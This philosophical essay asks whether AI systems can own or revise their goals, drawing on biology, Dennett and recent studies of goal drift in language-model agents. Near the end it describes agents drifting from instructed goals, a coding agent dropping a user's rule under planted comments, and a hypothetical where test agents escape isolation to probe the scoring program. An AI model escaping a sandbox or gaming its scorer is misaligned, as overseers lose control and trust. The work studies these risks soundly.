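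Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that these two claims use different notions of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But escaping human control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. A foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, whereas a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win. Müller and Cannon think that even somebody brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and revise it.

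Müller and Cannon also imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who fear such a program say it could work out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could consider this thought and reject it. A cleverer system is less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and if "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that anything is more important than winning. He sees the flexibility of human goals as a symptom of confusion about what we want, and says the closest human counterpart to a single-minded machine may be an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But he admits that this might be different if some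 goals are objectively better than others.

Häggström's reply works for a system with only one final goal. Müller and Cannon's examples don't show such a system revising its goal, because the general still wants to win the war and the adult already cares about the child. The person who counts sand comes closest, but she presumably also gets hungry, bored and lonely, so she can judge the counting by other desires. Their objection is stronger against the assumption that an intelligent system would have only one final goal. People have several, and they tend to reflect on them when they conflict, as Müller and Cannon point out.

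Totschnig goes further and argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world could well set its own final goal. His first argument is that what a goal means to a system depends on what the system believes. In an example he takes from Petersen, a paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper in the world and everyone who might clip it, which raises the question of whether the things it makes are still paperclips. More technical wording wouldn't settle every such question. Scientists define the metre in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, and each term depends on a theory that could turn out to be wrong. If somebody had told us long ago to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, we would have to decide whether to give up or to collect whatever they would have wanted if they had known better.

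Totschnig's second argument is that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He expects it to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from its own will. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope to control a general AI by giving it the right goal.

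The first argument is good, but it shows only that the content of a goal can shift while its wording stays the same. Totschnig's opponents can accept that. The second argument has a gap, because a system could know that people require reasons for their goals without requiring any for its own. Müller and Cannon mention a related dispute in ethics. Kant held that moral insight brings the motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this. If Hume is right, the AI would change its goal only if it already wanted its goals to be valid. It would be using that wish as its standard, and we would still have to explain where the wish came from.

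### Four kinds of goal change

Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal change" for four different things.

| Kind of change | Example | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misreading | The robot learns that by "tea" the person meant peppermint tea | What the person meant |
| Resolving a conflict | It decides how much a sleeping baby counts against a cup of tea | A weighting that neither goal supplies |
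| Reinterpreting a vague goal | It decides whether a "tidy" kitchen can have plants on the floor | Its understanding of what tidiness is for |
| Replacing a goal | It gives up tea for gardening | Another goal, an offer or a threat, or possibly nothing |

If a robot's final goal was to make what the person asked for, then it learns what that goal requires when it corrects a misreading of the request. The goal itself stays the same, and the finality argument supports making the correction.

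Conflicts between goals leave more for the system to decide. In Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a version of a talk by Omohundro, a machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide which to play and how to weigh them. He suggests that a system can express its preferences as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Suppose the kettle has a 50% chance of waking the baby. If tea has a value of 5 and waking the baby has a value of −8, making tea is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so the robot makes it. If waking the baby has a value of −12, making tea is worth −1, so the robot waits. If nobody has told the robot which value to use, it has to choose one itself. The finality argument can't rule out either choice, because it needs a single score for judging the change, and the robot doesn't have one until it has settled the weights.

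Reinterpretation is similar, except that the uncertainty is within one goal. If the person never thought about plants, the robot has no fact to discover about what she meant. Both readings fit the robot's goal, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer either. Totschnig's first argument is about changes of this kind.

Only replacement clearly goes against the finality argument. It is also the rarest of the four in the examples so far, since Nora at 40 resolves a conflict and Häggström's maximiser replaces its goal to serve the old one.

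The four kinds can look the same from outside. If the robot stops making black tea, it may have corrected a misreading, put the baby first, reinterpreted its goal or lost interest in tea. One way to tell is to see what would make it start again. If the person says she did want black tea after all, a robot that thought it had corrected a misreading will make some at once. One that has put the baby first will wait until the baby wakes up, and one that has lost interest in tea and taken up gardening will keep gardening.

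### Language-model agents that ask why

In 2020, Totschnig could say that existing machines had no general understanding of the world. His example was a self-driving car, whose understanding is limited to traffic. Language-model agents have broad knowledge of the world, including what philosophers have written about goals, so the dispute now applies to existing systems.

Long jobs give these agents an ordinary reason to think about their goals. When the travel firm's agent has finished comparing hotels in Florence, it needs to recall why it was comparing them. Its record shows that it needed a hotel for a customer's trip, and it is planning the trip because the customer asked. If it then asks why it does what customers ask, the record may not contain an answer. The firm may have instructed it to put customers first, but then it can ask why it follows the firm's instructions. It follows them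 because its training left it with dispositions to be helpful and honest and to finish what it starts, which nobody wrote down as one precise goal.

The agent may stop there and hand over the list of hotels, which is probably what usually happens. If it tries to say what its highest goal is, it will mostly be reinterpreting something vague. "Be helpful" might come to mean doing what the customer says, or doing what is good for her even if she objects. The agent might also imagine situations very unlike those in its training, such as having far more power than it does, and draw conclusions that its developers never tested. This can change what the agent does even if it doesn't replace its goal.

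Such reflection could also make further change less likely. An agent that notices its goals compete has a reason to rank them, and then to keep its later self from changing the ranking. But it also has a reason to be sure of the ranking before making it permanent, so the wish to protect its goals could be what first leads it to examine them.

Developers could test this by giving several copies of an agent the same long job and asking half of them to work out what their highest goal is and why. They could then give all the copies new tasks in which obedience, honesty and usefulness call for different actions. If the copies that had reflected chose differently from the others, the developers could correct one group's mistaken belief about what the customer wanted and see whether the difference disappeared. If the difference remained, the reflection would have changed more than how the agent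 read its instructions.

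## Goals that arise from self-maintenance

The travel firm's agent eventually runs out of reasons for doing what customers ask. A bacterium's reasons seem to have a firmer basis in its own survival, a goal nobody gave it. It swims towards sugar because sugar fuels the chemistry that holds it together, and if that chemistry stops for good, the bacterium no longer exists.

Some philosophers and biologists conclude that a system's goals are its own only if they arise from the system keeping itself in existence. This is a form of the origin view, but it avoids the regress of goals because it doesn't require a system to have chosen its first goal. On this view, the main reason the tea-making robot's goal isn't its own is that the robot would be no worse off without the tea, rather than that somebody ordered it.

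### Kant's watch and Jonas's torpedo

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In a watch, each wheel is there for the sake of the others and moves them, but no wheel makes another, and the watch can't replace a broken one. Its purpose comes from the watchmaker. A tree grows leaves that feed it, so its parts produce and maintain one another. Kant thought we therefore have to regard an organism as having a purpose within itself.

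Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) report in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* that Kant allowed people to talk as if organisms had purposes, as shorthand for physical events that nobody yet understood well. He didn't claim to know that organisms really have purposes. The philosopher Hans Jonas replied in the twentieth century that we can know life has purposes because we are alive ourselves.

Jonas also objected to the cybernetic claim, made by Rosenblueth and colleagues, that a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful because it corrects its own errors. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he answered that such a machine carries out a purpose but doesn't have one. In his view, a thing must need something to have a purpose, and organisms have needs because they can perish. An animal has to keep eating to stay alive, whereas a torpedo can sit on a shelf and remain a torpedo. *Defining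 Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes Jonas as saying of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

Being able to perish can't be enough to have goals, since a snowman can perish too, and the torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its target. Jonas's appeal to our own experience is also more convincing for dogs than for bacteria, which presumably don't feel hungry. But an organism, unlike a snowman, does something to prevent its own end, and a more recent theory is an attempt to specify exactly what it does.

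### How a cell sets its own standard

The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed what people call the organisational account. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it using a single cell:

1. A cell stays far from chemical equilibrium, so it needs a steady supply of matter and energy. Without one it falls apart.
2. Structures inside the cell channel this supply. Moreno and Mossio call them constraints. An enzyme, for example, speeds up one reaction and not another.
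3. The constraints maintain each other. Metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the fluid right, and both the pumps and the membrane consist of the proteins and fats that metabolism made.
4. Every constraint therefore depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. The theory's name for this is closure. The cell as a whole produces the conditions of its own existence, although it still needs food from outside.
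5. These conditions fix what counts as success. A pump that lets the fluid become too salty has failed, because the parts that depend on the fluid will stop working, and eventually the pump will too.

The fifth step derives a standard from a fact about chemistry. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* uses the heart as an example. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to pump, and to pump at a particular rate. No organ depends on the heart's thumping sound, so a quiet heart isn't faulty. Hurricanes and candle flames also use up energy, but Jaeger thinks organisms go further because they spend energy building the constraints that keep the whole process going.

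On this account the standard comes from how the organism works now. Barandiaran and Rama contrast it with a rival theory, on which a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, sugar would be good for the copy immediately, even though it had no ancestors. So this form of the origin view traces a goal to what sustains it now and doesn't require any particular history. In this it is closer to the present-structure view than to the claim that the person who ordered the tea controls the robot. It also differs from Babcock and McShea's account, which is about where a system's guidance is located rather than what makes that guidance right or wrong.

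### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues turn this approach into a test with three conditions. The first is individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer fail this condition because they form one "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The second is asymmetry, meaning that the system is the active source of its interaction with the world. The third is normativity, meaning that the system regulates this interaction by a standard of its own.

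The second condition is the hardest to pin down. An agent needn't supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can statistics always identify the agent, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues write the relation between a system in state *S* and an environment in state *E* roughly like this:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)  and  d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

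*Q* stands for the conditions under which the two affect each other. So far the equations are symmetrical, like Ismael's equations for the map and the ship. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only at certain times:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here the system changes *p*, which is one of the conditions in *Q*. The diver's leg muscles end her contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls her down. If a gust blows somebody else off the same rock, the wind, rather than the person, changes that condition.

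The table gives four of their cases, followed by a robot that drives to its charger when its battery falls to 20%.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Standard of its own | Agent in this respect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
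| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that recharges itself | Only for its activity | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |

The bacterium passes the test even though it can't detect its own position, only whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. It responds by changing how it rotates its flagella, the threads that propel it, and on average this takes it to where there is more sugar. The sugar feeds the metabolism that rebuilds its membrane and flagella. If it follows a chemical that it can't digest, it makes a mistake by a standard that comes from its own chemistry.

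The robot's battery turns its wheels, the wheels take it to the charger, and the charger refills the battery. Each process depends on another and would run down without it, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an individual. However, this loop sustains only the robot's activity. Its casing, wheels and program last just as well in storage, and plugging it in a year later restarts the same robot.

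Its standard is also divided between what the loop requires and what the engineer set. Suppose the charger is now so far away that the robot must turn back at 30% to reach it. The robot still follows the engineer's 20% and strands itself. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that satisfy only norms from outside shouldn't serve as models of agency. That objection seems to apply more to this robot than to one that learned from near misses to turn back sooner.

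The authors don't require an agent to be alive. They think networks of habits or patterns of brain activity might maintain themselves in a similar way. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also relies on their conditions not requiring life when asking whether groups of people, or people together with machines, can be autonomous agents.

### The laid track

Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that designed systems don't have goals of their own. If a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system can't regenerate itself by its own actions, then it can only follow the laws in its design, as a train follows a track that someone else laid. It may learn and adapt, but it eventually reaches a limit that the designer imposed. A system avoids this only if its limits result partly from its own activity.

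Di Paolo and Iizuka illustrated the problem with a simulated agent that moved left and right to catch falling shapes. An outside signal of 0 made it catch circles and avoid diamonds, and a signal of 1 reversed this. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. They then replaced the outside signal with a small oscillating circuit. When a shape appeared, the circuit settled on a high or a low value, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now looked capricious, catching a circle on one occasion and avoiding an identical one on the next.

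Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that this agent does not set its own goals, because the circuit could just as well sit in another room and steer the agent by remote control. The circuit only replaces a human controller with a module. Their objection would also apply to the tea-making robot, whose planner controls the arm.

But being in another room can't be what matters. If surgeons could move the part of a patient's brain that regulates thirst into the next room and connect it by radio, the thirst would still be the patient's. A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that this part of the brain would die if the patient never drank, whereas the circuit would keep oscillating if the agent never caught anything. The argument is then about which parts sustain each other, and it isn't a general objection to planners. An animal's planner could belong to it because the planner and the rest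 of the body sustain each other, as the liver and the rest of the body do.

Their second model has no module for choosing goals. They evolved simulated robots with two zones of neural activity, one linked to approaching light A and the other to approaching light B. The network's connections stayed fixed while its activity was inside either zone. When the activity was outside both, the connections changed until it returned to one of them. They then showed a robot both lights 100 times in random positions. It went to B for the first 25 trials and to A for about the next 35, then switched again. During periods when the robot kept approaching the same light, the lights' positions made little difference, but between these periods they often determined which light it approached.

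This looks more like a changing preference than the first agent's caprice did. But Di Paolo and Iizuka don't call the robot autonomous, because they fixed both zones themselves and nothing about its body was at risk. They don't rule out artificial autonomy, but they think the designer should create conditions in which a system can form and sustain itself, instead of specifying the system.

### Jaeger's case against algorithms

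Jaeger draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same tradition. He argues that algorithms can't be agents at all, and he gives three reasons:

- Organisms make themselves, so they have a goal nobody assigned them. An algorithm receives its objective, its data and the computer it runs on from people.
- In a cell, the reading of the genes produces the enzymes that read the genes, so nothing corresponds to a separation of software from hardware. A computer keeps the two as separate as possible.
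- Organisms live in a "large world", where they must work out which problems matter. An algorithm lives in a "small world", in which somebody has already defined every problem.

He grants that programs can have purposes and some autonomy, in the sense of selecting tasks without a person's direct help, but he thinks they always act on behalf of somebody else. He adds that a program makes no effort to persist, since people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

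Part of this argument is a prediction about abilities, which has held up poorly. Jaeger claimed that algorithms couldn't cope with ambiguity or use common sense, and that even the smartest language model would never set its own goals. Three years later, the island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied set themselves problems that nobody had defined in advance, such as how to climb the Spire.

The claim about ownership doesn't depend on the prediction. Jaeger could accept everything the island agents did and still say that they had nothing to lose, and that their curiosity came from a file and their training. But his point about storage is weaker than it sounds, because some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then revive, and nobody concludes that the revived bacteria have no goals. The more important difference is that a working bacterium has to rebuild its parts and a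 running program doesn't.

### Natural selection

An obvious objection is that the bacterium's goals come from evolution. The bacterium did not choose its genes, and it inherited the tendency to swim towards sugar because bacteria without it left fewer descendants. If a robot's goals are not its own because an engineer designed it, it is unclear why a bacterium's goals are its own, since natural selection shaped them.

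CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of research at a centre in Brussels, claims that evolution explains the lesser goals that help a system survive but not the goal of survival itself, because variation and selection need something that already maintains itself. The researchers look for the origin of self-maintenance in networks of reactions that happen to produce everything they use up. Most such networks are fragile, so the researchers count one as goal-directed only if it also recovers from disturbances. A convection cell, a circular current in heated liquid, fails this test because a small drop in the temperature difference across the liquid can destroy it.

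This explanation is still incomplete. Computer simulations have produced self-maintaining networks, but the researchers don't yet know under what conditions very resilient ones appear. It is still useful to distinguish why bacteria pursue sugar, which selection explains, from why sugar is good for them, which their present chemistry explains.

This reply makes it harder to exclude machines. If the bacterium's history doesn't count against it, a machine's history shouldn't either. And if having a say in one's organisation means redesigning it, the bacterium has hardly any, since it rebuilds itself from inherited genes. It has a say only in the sense that its own activity keeps it going, and an engineer could in principle build a machine whose own activity keeps it going too.

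### Goals that work against survival

People often pursue goals that make them less likely to survive. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and a firefighter goes back into a burning building to save a stranger. If only goals that serve self-maintenance are a person's own, these goals would seem not to qualify, yet they are among those people most readily call their own.

Jaeger answers in a footnote that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits an organism's offspring, relatives or other members of its species. That may explain why the tendency evolved, but the explanation relies on natural selection, not on the organism maintaining itself. It also doesn't explain the hunger striker, who may have no children and may be acting for people she has never met.

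Barandiaran and Rama have a better answer, because they extend self-maintenance beyond the body. A habit guides behaviour and grows stronger each time it is repeated. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but they think a web of habits that support each other can amount to an identity, with its own conditions for continuing. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Tap water would quench his thirst, but the drink also stands for comfort, nostalgia and the sort of person he is. The hunger striker could likewise be maintaining her identity as someone who doesn't give in, at the expense of her body.

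This covers the cases, but it risks covering too many, because almost any lasting goal supports some habit and it is hard to name one that would fail the test. The test could also apply to machines. When an island agent discovered a trick, it wrote the trick in its notes, which made it more likely to use the trick again after a reset. That is a small self-reinforcing habit, and an agent with hundreds of interdependent habits like this might have something like an identity to maintain. Barandiaran and Rama hold that artefacts get their goals from designers or users, but that may not be true of every artefact that builds up habits.

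### Learning as another source of goals

The American philosopher Fred Dretske traced a system's own reasons to learning instead of survival. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asks why an internal state that carries information about the world comes to control what a system does. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. An engineer gave the strip this job because the engineer knew what its bending indicated. A jay that eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick learns to avoid such butterflies. The sight of one now makes the jay turn away because of what it indicated in the jay's own past, so the jay has a reason of its own.

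Dretske's view distinguishes between the two robots that prefer trays. One prefers them because it broke cups for months, while the robot with the copied preference does so because of what the engineer knew. History therefore matters on Dretske's view in a way that it doesn't on the organisational account. His view also excludes much of what the bacterium does, since swimming towards sugar is an inherited response.

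Learning requires a standard for which outcomes are good or bad, though. The jay learns from being sick because it was already disposed to avoid sickness, and the robot learns from broken cups only because somebody made breakages count as bad. Dretske's account therefore explains well how a means can become a system's own, but it explains less about final goals. A defender of the self-maintenance view could combine it with Dretske's account by holding that survival sets the standard and that the system learns how to meet it.

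### A self-repairing machine with somebody else's task

Suppose a builder leaves a machine on the seabed to count fish. It draws power from the currents and makes its own spare parts, including parts for the equipment that makes them. Over the years it learns to shelter behind a reef when the water gets rough. The builder chose the task of counting fish and designed the machine to repair itself so that it would keep counting.

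| View | Is repairing itself the machine's own goal? | Is counting fish its own goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals belong to whoever first set them | No, the builder wanted the repairs | No |
| Goals come from self-maintenance | Yes | Only if counting helps to keep the machine going |
| Jaeger's stricter version | Only if the machine also makes its own control system, with no separate software | No, unless it becomes part of how the machine sustains itself |
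| Reasons come from learning | No, though sheltering behind the reef is its own | No, though methods of counting that it learned are its own |
| Present-structure view | Yes, if the machine can weigh and revise it | Yes, on the same condition |

All five views can accept that the machine steers itself, since it sets subgoals and reliably achieves them, but they disagree about what would count as a mistake. Suppose a storm damages both its camera and its part-making equipment, and it has enough material to mend only one. It mends the camera, counts fish for another month and then breaks down permanently. The builder needed only that one more month of data. On the self-maintenance view, the machine failed by its own standard, as a bacterium does when it follows the wrong chemical. If the builder's purposes set the only standard, the machine made no mistake. On the present-structure view, the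 answer depends on how the machine ranked counting fish against lasting longer.

The builder could also start delivering fresh material only in return for accurate counts. Counting would then help keep the machine in existence, much as baking rye loaves helps feed the baker. On the self-maintenance view, counting fish would become one of the machine's own goals, even though the builder chose the task and the machine counts exactly as before.

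## Subgoal drift and the power to change a system's goals

The builder of the fish-counting machine keeps some influence over it for as long as she delivers its material. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett imagines an owner who keeps none. The owner wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by being frozen until then in a capsule that needs constant power and protection. A fixed site could be well supplied but might become dangerous, so he builds the capsule into a robot that can move around, look for energy and avoid danger.

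Nobody will be awake to guide the robot, so it has to set its own subgoals. It will meet other robots with similar missions and have to compete or make deals with them. Dennett points out that some of its projects could take a century, and that some could go against its owner's interests however carefully the owner planned. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

Suppose that in its second century the robot joins an alliance of robots that share their power supplies, so that it can keep its owner frozen. Fifty years later there is a shortage, and the alliance tells every member to switch off whatever it can spare. If the robot now aims to protect its place in the alliance instead of its owner, it may switch off his capsule. The owner is still the origin of the robot's first goal, but he lost control of the robot when he was frozen and has no more say in this decision than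 a stranger would.

This is a problem for the origin view, on which control lies wherever the goals came from. But it doesn't show that the robot gained the control its owner lost. If the other robots persuaded it to join and could persuade it to leave, they would have some of the control.

### Genes and people

Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines, built by genes and carrying those genes into the next generation. Dennett used the robot story to argue that if the robot's purposes derive from its owner's, ours derive from our genes in much the same way.

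The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the parallel in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Genes act too slowly to control an animal from moment to moment, so they build it to respond by itself. They keep some behaviour on a short leash, such as blinking when something flies towards the eye. Other behaviour is on a long leash, where genes supply only general goals and the brain works out how to pursue them. A long leash lets an animal's interests conflict with those of its genes. People enjoy sex because it led to children in the past, but couples who use contraception get the enjoyment without the children. In the opposite case, a honeybee that stings an intruder dies but helps copies of its genes in the hive. Stanovich thinks people can recognise such conflicts and put their own interests ahead of their genes'.

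Talk of what genes want is a figure of speech, though. Genes can't detect that a couple is using contraception. Natural selection can favour inherited traits that lead people to have more children, but this takes many generations and doesn't stop the couple. Genes are therefore a weaker example of lost control than the frozen owner, who once had control. Stanovich also warns that people who escape their genes' purposes may end up serving ideas that, like chain letters, spread only because they are good at spreading. So escaping one outside source of goals isn't enough for self-control.

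### Goals that training gets wrong

Training can produce a similar split between the goal somebody rewards and the goal a system pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

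The researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin throughout training, so the goal they meant to give it never changed. Their training produced the goal it actually learned, but they didn't intend it. The agent didn't choose that goal either, because nothing in its training distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

### Drift in the middle of a job

A language-model agent can also lose its goal after training, in the middle of a job. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this as goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They put each of four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In some runs, they prompted the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then used emails and news articles to pressure it to make money. In others, they swapped the two goals.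 None of the messages contained a direct order to change its goal.

Arike and colleagues scored the drift by taking the share of its budget that an agent put into companies that fit its goal in a run without pressure, and subtracting the share it put there under pressure. An agent that put in 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2. When the prompt just stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was to make money. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced the drift considerably.

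In another experiment, Arike and colleagues tested whether an agent would keep pursuing a subgoal after it had served its purpose. The prompt told the agent to make money first, as a step towards cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to sell its polluting companies and buy cleaner ones. The researchers were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system permanently adopts a goal that was originally only a means. Castelfranchi described this change as a means becoming an end.

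Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more when they had spent longer making money. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, but it was slow to sell some of its old holdings in the hardest runs. The models were generally worse at selling their existing holdings than at buying the right things.

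Agents that keep buying oil companies may be repeating their earlier actions rather than valuing money for its own sake. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. They replaced everything an agent had done in the first phase with meaningless strings of characters, leaving the messages it had received in place. The more of these strings the record contained, the more the agents drifted, apparently because they continued the pattern. An agent that produces gibberish after seeing dozens of examples of it hasn't adopted gibberish as a goal. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

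### Newer agents and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, all of which showed practically no drift over 30 rounds under the same kind of pressure. The models then continued, for 10 rounds, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

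In a harder version with a planned switch between goals, only GPT-5.1 always recovered fully. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept inherited investments that didn't fit it. Some of the drift probably came from misunderstanding the prompt rather than giving up the goal. GPT-5 mini did poorly when the prompt didn't say that the budget included existing holdings, but consistently followed the goal when it did.

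Models can also drift more readily towards one value than another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming requests and a rule to follow throughout. In one case, the rule was to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking it again before sensitive operations. The code included comments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth request. When the rule was to put security first and the comments were in favour of speed, the model hardly drifted.

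Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon instructions that conflict with values they hold strongly, such as security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, drifting away from privacy. They also warn that anyone who can edit the code could use a model's values to make it ignore its instructions.

This complicates the origin view. The rule came from the user, the preference for security came from training, and the comments could have come from a stranger. If the agent breaks the rule, all three have contributed to its behaviour, and we can't tell which of them is in control just by knowing where each goal came from.

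Breaking the rule isn't always clearly a failure either. If a real security team had written the comments, a sensible employee might have stopped and asked, or even followed them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats this as an open problem, because current testing has no general criterion for distinguishing an agent that adapts its priorities to new intelligence from one that drifts by pursuing a mistaken interpretation of its orders.

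Sometimes an agent's goal changes without anyone arguing for the new one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes a silent shift in an agent's objective from a decline in its accuracy. One possible cause of such a shift is the software that compresses an agent's record to save space. Suppose the travel firm's agent has recorded that the customer wants a hotel in Florence for under £700 and uses a wheelchair. If compression removes the mention of the wheelchair, the agent may search competently for a hotel she can't enter, a goal that neither she, the firm nor the agent chose.

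### Longer chains of subgoals

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) argues that as agents delegate work to each other in longer chains, a person's first instruction constrains each intermediate subgoal less, though it still partly constrains the overall result. Even two agents that can each choose only how to pursue a goal have some freedom over goals as a pair, because one sets a goal for the other.

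For example, a customer asks for a week in Italy, and the lead agent asks a helper to find a hotel in Florence. The helper asks a second helper to compare guest reviews, and the second helper asks a third to write a program that collects them. Someone who knew only the customer's request could hardly have predicted that last task.

The argument is plausible, but Miehling and colleagues don't measure the effect, and its size must depend on what each agent passes on. If each handover has an independent 95% chance of preserving what the customer cares about, ten handovers have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all preserving it. But if every agent can read her original request, one agent's mistake needn't affect the next.

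Someone outside the chain can also correct it along the way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. One of the paper's agents had to identify an actress as the first step in answering a question. It found her in its first search, then searched for the same film three more times. In a team of agents, a checker that accepts only answers beyond doubt may keep rejecting good ones.

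Shen and colleagues trained another model to watch the agents and intervene. On seven sets of questions, it improved a single agent's performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. Without that training, the model improved the single agent's performance by only 1.84 points and made a team of five agents perform worse. An outside supervisor can therefore correct a system without setting its subgoals, but a poor one may make it perform worse.

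### A subgoal that nobody asked for

A subgoal can also lead agents somewhere they were never meant to go. Suppose a company gives hundreds of agents a programming test on computers that should be cut off from everything else. Some of the agents get out and start looking for the program that scores the test, and the company doesn't notice until a week later.

Nobody asked these agents to study the scoring program, and the company had little control over them that week. It could have switched them off at any time, but this power didn't help much when people there didn't know what the agents were doing.

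But none of this would show that the agents governed themselves. Finding out how a test is scored is an obvious means to scoring well, which may have been their goal all along. To show self-government, the evidence would have to show that the agents could weigh scoring well against other goals and give it up if something mattered more. The number of agents doesn't settle the question either, because hundreds of agents reacting to each other's messages might be directed by a shared plan, like Ismael's ship, or act without one, like her termites.

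### Whoever can change the goal now

These cases suggest an alternative view, that control belongs to whoever can change or stop a system's goal now rather than to whoever originally set it. On this view, the frozen owner loses control when he goes into the capsule. The neuroscientists who can press Plum's button again still have some control, but the psychologists who have finished with Sally don't. The view fits Dennett's point that remote control requires a continuing power to intervene.

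However, "can" may mean either permission or ability. A child who can reach the thermostat is able to turn it up to 30 °C, even if her parents have forbidden it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, bases his definition of autonomy on permission. His central notion is a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal creates the mandate and can revoke it. An agent is delegated while it has a mandate in force and autonomous otherwise.

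For Ferreira, whether an agent is autonomous doesn't depend on where its goals came from. If a builder gives an agent all its goals but retains no authority over it, the agent is autonomous from its first step. A self-driving car is delegated, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Even a thermostat has a minimal mandate, since the person who turns the dial gives it a task and can change or cancel it. Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than a delegated agent because it doesn't meet his conditions for agency.

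He also separates authority from the power to shut a system down. The principal holds the mandate, while the owner, who may be a different party, keeps the agent running and can switch it off. Suppose a software company runs an assistant for an accountant. If she withdraws her mandate, the assistant may no longer act for her, although the company can keep it running. The company can also switch it off while her mandate is still in force. An autonomous agent has no principal but still has an owner, and Ferreira thinks every agent should have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

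When one agent delegates to another, Ferreira requires the second agent's permissions to stay within what the first has granted:

permitted behaviour of agent *j* ⊆ behaviour that agent *i* delegated to *j*

So if a customer lets the lead agent spend £1,500, it isn't allowed to authorise a helper to spend £2,000. This is compatible with Miehling and colleagues' argument, because the customer's request may become a poorer and poorer guide to what each helper does while her spending limit still binds all of them. But the limit only governs what agents are allowed to do, and an agent can break it.

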